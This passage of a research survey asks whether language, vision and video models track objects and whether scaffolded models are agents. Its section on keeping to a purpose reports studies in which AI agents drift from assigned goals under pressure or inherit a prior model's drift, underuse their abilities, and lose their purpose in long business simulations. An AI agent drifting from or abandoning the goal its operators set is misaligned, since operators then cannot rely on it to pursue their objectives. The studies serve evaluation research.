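The limit applies to handling sequences of every length, so a transformer can still track five cups through quite long ones. If each round of combining took two layers, a transformer with 48 layers could do 24 rounds, enough for 2 to the power of 24 changes, or almost 17 million. The limit therefore doesn't explain why a large model makes mistakes after a handful of operations. The likelier explanation is that its training never led it to a method that good. In practice, though, the problem gets harder as the number of changes grows. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used this to make a harder version of the box test, with up to 31 operations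 and questions about every box.

Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. Suppose the model writes out the arrangement after each change, first "B A C D E", then "B C A D E", and so on. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next change, so it takes the same small amount of work every time. A thousand changes require 1,000 lines but no extra layers. Tang and colleagues cite several studies that found this benefit. They suggest that written steps may also help because the signals inside the model have to last over a shorter stretch of text. In CodeLlama, the removal signal at the box number got weaker with every further operation.

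These findings may not fully apply to current systems, because the newest language models tested came out in 2024 or early 2025 and had to answer immediately. Models that reason in writing before answering can avoid both the mathematical limit and some of the mistakes. They would then track the objects partly by writing down their arrangement, much as a person keeps score on paper.

### Street maps and orbits

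The strongest evidence on the sceptic's side comes from models that predict almost perfectly but seem to have a confused representation of what they are predicting. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen using a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is almost never full.

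They then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "south-west", and the model had to predict the next direction. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on shortest routes from maps with slightly altered distances, which they call noisy shortest paths, and a third on random routes.

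In all three models, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. But Vafa and colleagues also used a stricter test, which checked whether a model treated the same directions as possible after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a perfect map would score 1, the model trained on random routes scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

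The researchers also tried to draw a map from the random-route model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model made them. The map they drew from those directions was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

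*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) disputes this for the random-route model. The researchers examined the model's internal activity instead of drawing a map from its directions. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they ran 200 test cases. In each, they took two intersections that were one move from the same destination but required different moves, and replaced the activity pattern for one with the pattern for the other. The model then made the right move for the new position in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection and none when they left the activity unchanged.

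On their account, the model represents the map well but sometimes misidentifies the current position on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so the model can confuse one intersection with another when the signal for the current position is weak. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on Vafa and colleagues' test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A perfect score is 1, so the intervention fixed only part of the problem.

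The other two models had different results, as the table shows. In the detour test, the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi to take the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Score on Vafa and colleagues' test | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably | Journeys completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 12.7% | 0.0% |
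| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 0.05 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The noisy-shortest and random-route models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. The random-route model saw more routes, but the kind of route probably matters too. Shortest routes leave out most of the ways a taxi could move, and a model can predict them without learning how the streets connect. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games did well on their test, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they forced it to play unexpected moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably concludes that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as its training data require.

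In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a small amount of new information and checked whether its extrapolations followed Newton's law of gravity. When they used it to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense.

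This is good evidence against the idea that a model that predicts accurately always learns the underlying laws. It has less bearing on agency, because a system can track objects without knowing the laws that govern them. Astronomers followed individual planets across the sky long before Newton, and the bottle robot can register a rolling bottle without knowing any mechanics.

### Objects in a text and objects in the surroundings

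All these experiments concern things described in a text or a list of moves, whereas the bottle robot has to register things in its own surroundings. The word "pill" already distinguishes the pill from the box around it, but the robot has to find the edges of a bottle in an image. A story also describes every change, but the robot isn't told when a bottle has rolled behind a glass.

Mistakes also have different consequences for a language model and the robot. The text of a story determines where a key is, and there is no actual key for the model to find or miss. If the robot is wrong about where a bottle is, its gripper misses it. The taxi model comes closest to the robot's situation, because its own turns determine where the taxi goes next. But its Manhattan consists only of directions, with no streets it could see or drive down.

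The evidence therefore covers only the tracking of objects described in text. It counts against the strong claim that learning from patterns could never produce binding or an up-to-date representation of a changing situation, since some trained networks have and use both. They are weak at telling apart two things with the same name, which a robot would have to do whenever two identical bottles stood on its table. Testing whether a learned system can also register the objects around it would require a system whose input is not already divided into named things.

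## What experiments on vision and video models show about tracking objects

A robot that sets bottles upright has to register them in camera images, which are grids of unlabelled coloured pixels. Registering objects has separate parts, and researchers have tested these in networks that learned from pictures or video.

### Picking out objects in a picture

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, much as a language model does for each word. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these numbers show which patches belong to the same object. The researchers trained a probe on pairs of patches from photographs in which people had outlined the objects, but the vision transformers had not learned from outlines. The best of them, DINOv2,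 had learned to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture.

The probe classified 90.2 per cent of pairs correctly for the large version of DINOv2. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent. For MAE, a vision transformer that learned by reconstructing missing pixels, the probe reached only 76.3 per cent. The ability therefore seems to depend on what a network learns to do, since the transformer design alone does not guarantee it.

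DINOv2 also seems to use this information. When the researchers shuffled the part of its activity that the probe relied on among the patches, the network's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and a program that used its activity to outline individual objects became less accurate. They caution that the probe may not separate this information cleanly from the rest of the activity.

One test picture contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe increasingly distinguished one car from another in the network's middle layers, then increasingly grouped all the red cars together in later layers. This counts against Salay's view that machine learning systems deal only with kinds of thing, since the network distinguished individuals at one stage, although it later lost much of that distinction.

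*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal is mostly local. The further apart two patches of an object are, the less likely a probe is to connect them, though the likelihood levels off above zero. The signal is therefore weaker for large objects. It also separates two objects of the same kind less reliably than two of different kinds. Partly covering an object makes no difference after controlling for object size. These networks may represent which neighbouring patches belong together better than they represent whole objects, which would be a problem for a robot looking at a large bottle or two similar bottles side by side.

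### Connecting properties with objects

Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that these models mark each object by its position in the picture, regardless of what the object is, and use the marks to connect objects with their properties. The marks resemble the ones text models use to connect objects with boxes. When a model paired properties with the wrong objects, the researchers could trace the error to a failure of this marking.

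Visual search shows why such errors occur. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen2.5-VL could tell if a picture contained, for example, a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The model represents colours and shapes separately and reuses them in different combinations. Its representation of the green T therefore overlaps with those of all the other letters, and the paper traces the model's mistakes to interference between these representations. A separate representation for each combination would prevent the interference, but ten colours and 26 letters would then need 260 representations instead of 36.

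Counting similarly requires a system to keep each object distinct from those it has already counted. But mistakes in crowded pictures are weak evidence that a model does not register objects, because people also find it hard to search for combinations of features, and researchers think the same sort of interference is responsible.

### Measuring surprise in infants and models

A still picture cannot show whether a system keeps track of an object over time. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with infants, who cannot say what they expect, so they use the violation-of-expectation test. They show infants two events that are as alike as possible, except that one is physically impossible. If the infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation.

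For example, a ball rolls behind one pillar, crosses a gap and rolls behind a second pillar. In the impossible version, the ball never appears in the gap but still comes out from behind the second pillar. Infants aged two and a half months look longer at this version. They might look longer for other reasons, such as preferring one of the displays, so experimenters usually get them used to the scene first.

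Researchers calculate a video model's surprise from its prediction error. They give the model the beginning of a video, have it predict what follows, and measure the distance between its prediction and what the video shows. Suppose the errors in three successive frames are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 when the ball crosses the gap, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 when it does not.

Surprise at the possible event: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.2

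Surprise at the impossible event: (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4

The model gets this pair right because its surprise is greater for the impossible event. Guessing would give 50 per cent over many pairs.

### PLATO and the value of having objects

In 2022, Piloto and colleagues used this test to find out whether representing a scene as separate objects helps a model. Their model, PLATO, stored a separate description of each object and predicted what each would do next, taking the others into account. They compared it with a "flat" model that stored a single description of the whole scene. The flat model had the same capacity for describing a frame and about four million more adjustable weights than PLATO.

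Both models learned from 300,000 short computer-generated videos that did not include the test events. The researchers made the impossible test videos by rearranging frames from possible ones, so that every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames also appeared in a possible video. A model therefore could not succeed just by noticing an odd picture or a sudden jump. The table gives the percentage of cases in which surprise was greater for the impossible events.

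| Expectation tested | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89 | 71 |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73 | 69 |
| Objects do not vanish | 68 | 51 |
| Solid objects do not pass through one another | 72 | 50 |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66 | 49 |

The psychologist Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, told Scientific American that the comparison showed learning from experience goes far, "but only so far".

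However, PLATO did not have to find or follow the objects itself, because the software that produced the videos supplied each object's outline and identified it from one frame to the next. The study therefore shows that a system that can already register objects learns more easily how they behave. It leaves open whether a system without built-in objects could learn to register them. In informal early trials, PLATO's advantage was also much smaller when the training videos closely resembled the tests.

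### Learning by prediction alone

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests Meta's V-JEPA, a model with no built-in concept of objects. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. An encoder network turns the visible parts into an abstract description, and a predictor network uses it to predict the description of the hidden parts. Because V-JEPA does not have to predict individual pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

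V-JEPA got 98 per cent of pairs right on a violation-of-expectation test called IntPhys, and 66 and 62 per cent on two other such tests. A video model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA trained repeatedly on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys.

On one of the harder tests, trained models scored 71 per cent on whether objects continue to exist, compared with 54 per cent for untrained models. But they did not do significantly better than untrained models on collisions or on whether solid objects block one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. These are each model's best scores, because the researchers chose the amount of preceding video that gave the highest accuracy for each property.

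They concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. But several of the same researchers then helped to make a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), on which the models did much worse. It contains 1,416 realistic videos in sets of four. An event that is possible in one half of a set is impossible in the other half. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away from them.

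| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Not included in the comparison | 96.4% |

These are the models' best results from several runs with different settings. Bordes and colleagues think the greater demand on short-term memory is one reason for the drop. The test remains difficult for some newer models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes on the internal activity of several video models instead of measuring surprise. The probes could tell possible from impossible videos only 55 to 68 per cent of the time, so the low scores are not just a result of measuring surprise.

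### What prediction error responds to

High scores can mislead too, since a model's prediction error may rise for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball continues to fall |
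|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

If V-JEPA 2's error measured physical impossibility, it would be higher for a falling ball than a stopping one when there was a platform underneath, and the reverse when there was an opening. Across 256 versions of the scene, its average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so it depended on how the ball moved, regardless of what was underneath. A test with only the opening would have suggested that the model predicted unsupported objects would fall.

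Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found a related problem with averaging errors over a whole scene. If the impossible video raises the error by 0.05 in each of the ten patches where a ball should be, but lowers it by 0.01 in each of the other 90, the total change is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The model then gets the pair wrong even though its error rose in the right place. Xu and Cai tested a V-JEPA that was still learning from head-camera videos of infants and young children. The error over the whole scene and the error at the site of the violation gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. For 19 of those pairs, the model was right only by the whole-scene measure, so it was counted as correct because of errors in the wrong places. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

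Training on the effects of actions may make a model's prediction error a better guide to impossible movement. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) tested models that predict what will happen after a given action. In some trials, the object that the model controlled jumped to another place, which no action could cause. In others, something in the scene changed colour. On a task with two rooms, a standard model's prediction error was 1.3 times as large for the jump as for the colour change. The ratio was 7.5 for a model trained to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point. The difference between the models was smaller on the other two tasks.

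### Hidden balls and moving boxes

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, avoided the problems with overall error by examining V-JEPA 2's prediction for the place where a hidden object should be. They showed the model computer-generated scenes with a ball, then hid the strip the ball was moving through. They compared the model's prediction for that strip with two versions of it, one with the ball and one without. The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball.

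| Version of V-JEPA 2 | Moving ball, just hidden | Moving ball, 0.27 seconds later | Stationary ball, average after half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 58% | 0% | 16% |
| Middle | 92% | 0% | 41% |
| Largest | 98% | 17% | 13% |

All three versions lost the moving ball almost immediately. They also did badly with the stationary ball, although copying the last view would have scored about 97 per cent. A faint trace of the moving ball remained in the middle version's predictions, but it was too weak to bring them closer to the scene with the ball than to the one without it. When the researchers hid 90 per cent of the rest of the scene, as in the middle version's original training, that version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two did not.

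The model had the information it needed. When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, a probe on the encoder's activity could tell whether the box contained a ball at least 91 per cent of the time, for up to 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes after half a second. The encoder need not remember the ball, because it processes the whole clip at once and can use the earlier frames directly. The predictor has access to the same clip but makes little use of what it shows.

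Tracking a ball inside a moving box is the same problem as tracking a coin under a moving cup. Xie and Alanwar also gave this task to Cosmos, which generates video piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Cosmos favoured the ball's reappearance in 87 per cent of scenes after 2.1 seconds when the box stayed still, but in only 23 per cent when the box moved. A system that remembers where the coin was hidden but does not follow the cup would fail in the same way.

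Video generators also lose objects in more realistic scenes. In one test in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), three balls roll behind a screen, and the model has to continue the video so that they come out with the same colours and in the same lanes. Some models failed to do this. In another test, a screen moves across three objects. In the video generated by Seedance 2.5, the screen left an empty area behind as it moved, and the objects then suddenly appeared there.

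In *MemoBench* (2026), which uses 360 clips of objects leaving and re-entering the view, no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear. Some models got misleadingly high scores for consistency because they barely moved the camera, so objects rarely left the view. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tests whether generated worlds also change correctly while out of view. Keeping track of what has happened to the things in a scene is harder than preserving an old picture of it. Of the nine models tested, the one that best preserved unchanging things started only 31.7 per cent of the events that were supposed to happen.

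### More scale, different training or built-in structure

DINOv2 learned to pick objects out of a picture without being given any outlines, so the sceptic's claim that learned systems need built-in structure to register objects is weakest for this task. The claim is more plausible for hidden objects, since PLATO, which has such structure, did well, and the largest V-JEPA 2 model was little better than the smallest at keeping a moving ball in its predictions.

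Further training helped, although increasing the model's size had not. When Xie and Alanwar trained the smallest V-JEPA 2 further on ordinary videos, it kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. In another experiment, they trained only the predictor of the middle-sized version, for 3,000 steps, on computer-generated scenes in which a ball entered a box. Before this training, it predicted the ball inside the opened box in at most 17 per cent of scenes. Afterwards it did so every time, even when the box had moved, and in 85 to 97 per cent of scenes with backgrounds from real videos. Neither improvement required a separate memory for each object.

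Some of what the model learned was closer to a habit than to tracking. After the training with boxes, the predictor's output still implied that a hidden ball was present even when the end of the clip showed that it had gone. Another predictor, trained on clips of a coin in a hand, learned to predict that the coin would be there when the hand opened, even if somebody had taken it away before the hand closed. The researchers then trained the encoder as well and included examples in which the coin was taken away. This removed the error on a handful of new clips from the collections used in training. But on 39 clips of hands from a different collection, the model still predicted the coin about 40 per cent of the time after it had been taken away.

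A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has learned to track hidden objects. Training with boxes raised the middle version's IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. Training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame could hardly teach a model that objects persist, yet it raised the score from the same baseline to 88.7 per cent.

Newborn chicks provide a cleaner test of built-in structure than the infants often cited as evidence for it. Researchers can control everything chicks see from the time they hatch, while even infants of two and a half months have had weeks of visual experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised some chicks in artificial surroundings where they saw thousands of violations of object permanence and no normal examples. These chicks still behaved as if hidden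 objects continue to exist, just like chicks raised with normal events. The researchers concluded that this expectation develops before hatching and that contrary experience does not easily change it.

V-JEPA 2 is very different, because its predictions about hidden objects depended on which videos it was trained on and which parts of them were hidden during training. The chick study shows that an animal can have an expectation about objects that does not come from its own experience, and such an expectation may be more dependable than one learned from videos. But the study doesn't show that learning could never produce the same expectation, or how much experience adds to what chicks have at hatching.

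Some failures happen simply because the model processes only a short clip at a time, and neither scale nor better training data can fix these. V-JEPA models typically process three or four seconds of video, so if a bottle has been behind a box for a minute, nothing in the current clip shows that it is there. To keep track of the bottle, the model would need to carry a record of it from one clip to the next.

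## Whether adding memory, tools and a loop makes a model an agent

Many systems that companies sell as agents in 2026 are trained models inside scaffolds. The scaffold's memory is a record that outlasts any single input. A video model has no such record of a bottle that stays hidden for longer than the model's clip.

### One cycle and a renamed file

Suppose somebody asks a coding system to correct the sales tax in a file called prices.py and to leave backup.py, an identical copy, alone. While the system is working, a colleague renames prices.py to rates.py. The system's next attempt to open the file fails, and the following cycle might go like this:

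1. Observe. The scaffold puts together an input for the model from the user's request, a list of tools and a log of recent events. The log ends with an error message, because no file called prices.py exists any more.
2. Write to memory. The model writes a note that prices.py has gone and that backup.py is the copy it must not edit. The scaffold saves the note.
3. Choose a tool. The model outputs a command to search the folder for the line that calculates the tax.
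4. Act. The scaffold, which is an ordinary program, runs the command.
5. Read the result. The search finds the line in rates.py and backup.py, and the scaffold adds this to the log. The next cycle starts from the longer log.

In the next cycle, the model can re-identify the missing file as rates.py by elimination, because its note rules out the other one. If the colleague had renamed both files, the system could not have told them apart by their contents. Many operating systems give each file a number that renaming doesn't change, so the system could still have found the right file if it had recorded that number earlier. Otherwise it would have had to guess, like the tracker of cups when they are swapped behind a screen.

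| Step | Object registration | Purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The log already has names for things, so the model need not pick them out | The request is in the input again | None |
| Write to memory | The note can connect a file's past with its present | The note can preserve the request or distort it | None yet |
| Choose a tool | The model has to match its record to a file in the folder | The request affects what happens next | The model selects the action |
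| Act | The operating system finds files by name | None | The scaffold carries out the action |
| Read the result | An error shows that a name no longer fits | The result shows whether the file is fixed | The model can correct its course |

Ordinary software handles most of the memory, tools and loop. The trained model matters most when it chooses a tool, because it must then combine the request with the record. A scaffold around a model that chose commands at random would still have memory, tools and a loop, but it would have no purpose, so the loop alone does not make an agent. Good choices are not enough on Butlin's account either, because the model must also have learned from the results of such choices.

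### A memory joined to a laboratory

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that language models are not yet agents but that engineers may already have the parts to build an agent. They count a system as an agent if things can be up to it. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment, and its actions change all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals beyond those that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try cracking anything it finds.

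They argue that language models in scaffolds fell short of being minimal agents because engineers prepare them for particular tasks and tell them how to use particular tools. Such a system's behavior therefore reflects the type of system it is more than its individual history.

In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town in which ChatGPT controlled each character. A character started with a paragraph about its identity and kept a growing record of its actions and their results. Before each action, the software retrieved the relevant entries, and from time to time the character summarised its record in statements such as "I like music". When the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could argue that these characters are genuine agents within the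 simulation, although Park and colleagues say they are not.

The other system was Coscientist, by Boiko and colleagues, in which GPT-4 searched the web, read equipment manuals, ran code and operated devices in a real chemistry laboratory. But it had only four tools and kept no information from one experiment to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining Coscientist's tools with a memory like that of the characters, and letting the system learn to use new tools or write its own.

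Their threshold is higher than minimal agency and excludes single-celled organisms, because those organisms' responses depend on their species and not on individual learning. They do not discuss object registration, but a system would keep its record of a particular file or cup in an accessible history. The simulated characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented details, and a coding system that did this could easily edit the wrong file.

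Later systems match parts of the proposal. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform on which language-model agents can run for any length of time without losing their state and use live data from outside the simulation. In one test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the model could run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. These examples show a lasting history and an adaptive repertoire, but neither is the kind of laboratory system van Lier and Muñoz-Gil had in mind. The match is weakest for new goals. Chai and Railton observe that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, which work out only sub-goals and plans, whereas natural agents also change their end goals.

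### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on tasks and measures each task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

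A model with such a figure still fails half of the 16-hour tasks, and the figure does not mean that the model works alone for 16 hours. The figure also describes a model and its scaffold together. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks and left out some older models, partly because they would have needed significant changes to their scaffolds.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model's performance depends on writing things down. It estimates that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. METR tested a different model on different tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but those differences alone probably don't explain the gap between minutes and hours.

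Interactive games provide more direct evidence about objects. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made up of such games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games presuppose "objectness", which means seeing parts of the grid as persistent things that can move, collide or go out of view behind others. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

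In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness (the scaffold for a test) and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a lower reasoning setting, and at the highest setting it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

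This goes beyond the tests with boxes and pills, because the input is coloured cells, with no words for the objects in it. Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates and unfinished plans. One note gave a turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing. It is hard to see how a system could do so well at these games without registering objects in some way. The games are also designed for players who can recognise when something on the grid is pursuing a goal. This comes close to Longin's harder test, although Astra could predict a guard's route without attributing a goal to the guard.

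The evidence has limits. Each cell has exactly one colour, so finding an object's edges is much easier than in a camera image. As ARC Prize points out, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. Nobody can tell from a score whether the model represents an object as the same individual over time or only works out its position again from each grid.

### Keeping to a purpose

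A system that does well on a task may still drift from its goal when something pushes it towards another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. They gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit, and then sent it news articles and emails that favoured another, such as reducing emissions. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, when given explicit instructions, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the earlier text as that text got longer.

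Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step like this:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that do not, and T is the total budget. If 80 per cent of the budget is in suitable shares and 20 per cent is not, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means complete adherence and 1 means complete drift.

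The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, they continued in the wrong direction. The sceptic would expect this of a system that extrapolates patterns, since both models continued the pattern in the log instead of pursuing the goal in their instructions. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, so a learned system doesn't have to behave this way.

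*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

A model can also fall short by not trying hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

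Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, using unreliable measurements of their heights. If random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 17, and the model builds one of 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Most models in the study scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, even though they estimated heights reasonably well when that was their only task. The study predates the strongest current models, but its distinction between lacking an ability and not using it still applies.

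Some failures begin when a model misunderstands its situation. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Their runs typically went wrong after they misread the state of the business, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not. The models then went off on tangents or abandoned the task. Running out of memory did not explain this, since performance usually stalled well after the memory was full. These failures are, at least initially, epistemic in Pettit's sense, and an agent can have them. The later looping and self-contradiction that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls "meltdown" are harder to reconcile with agency, because the model may no longer be pursuing a coherent purpose.

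More recent systems still have trouble over long periods. In *MerchantBench* (2026), some models running a simulated online shop gradually stopped following up on their own decisions. Others stayed active but stopped working towards increasing the shop's net assets, or stuck with policies that were not working. Such systems fall short of the unity of purpose that Shea requires.

All these studies infer purposes from behaviour. Arike and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance and make no claims about what is going on inside the models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. Using probes, they decoded from its activity a rough map of the grid that included its own position and the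 goal's. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map, which suggests that many of its mistakes were epistemic too.

But when the researchers altered the model's activity to move the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, so they could not establish that the model used the map the probes had found. In another test, the model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. An association from training seems to have competed with the goal in the prompt.

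### Whether file names and logs do the tracking

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that the scaffold does the tracking. On this view, the operating system connects a name to a file, the log records what happened, and the model copies the name into its next command. The scores partly support this, because they fall sharply when a harness keeps less of the model's reasoning and history. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games when the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. It scored 38.3 per cent when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised the history.

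A defender can reply that the record contained what the model had worked out for itself. The games do not come with a list of objects, so Astra had to identify objects before it could write notes about them. When somebody renames prices.py, the label the scaffold relied on stops working, and the model has to restore the connection.

A test like the one with the cups could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give a system two identical files, have it note which one to repair, and then swap the files' names, leaving a record in the log. A system that follows names would repair the wrong file, while one that follows files would correct its note. If a system succeeded with many files and swaps, it would be hard to deny that the model and its notes together were keeping track of individuals.

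The sceptic is right that such a result would not show that the model could do this without its notes. But minimal agency does not require the record to be kept in any particular place. If the bottle robot kept the positions of its bottles on a separate disk, it would still set the right bottle upright.

### Which thing would be the agent

"The agent" might mean the model, one running instance of it, or the whole assembly of instance, notes, tools and loop. The model is a poor candidate because the same fixed weights can run in one scaffold that maximises profit and another that minimises emissions, so we can't attribute a single purpose to it. A running instance has one task and one history, but it can't open a file without tools, whereas the assembly can do everything the task requires.

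A sceptic can object that nothing marks where the assembled system ends. Its notes and the file it is repairing may be on the same disk, yet the notes are supposed to belong to the agent and the file to its environment. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, suggest regarding language models as pattern-completion systems or as components of a larger computational system. They call the agency of such systems a facade, and worry that calling them agents hides how they work. Miyahara's objection that no single thing in a chatbot is the agent seems to apply here too.

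The defender can draw the boundary by what each part does. The system uses the notes to choose its actions, and the file is what it acts on. The system can repair the file if somebody corrupts it, but corrupted notes lead it to choose the wrong actions.

Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment also supports treating the assembly as the agent. They replaced the model but kept the record, and some of the new models continued the earlier model's drift while others corrected it. So both the record and the model affected which goal the system pursued.

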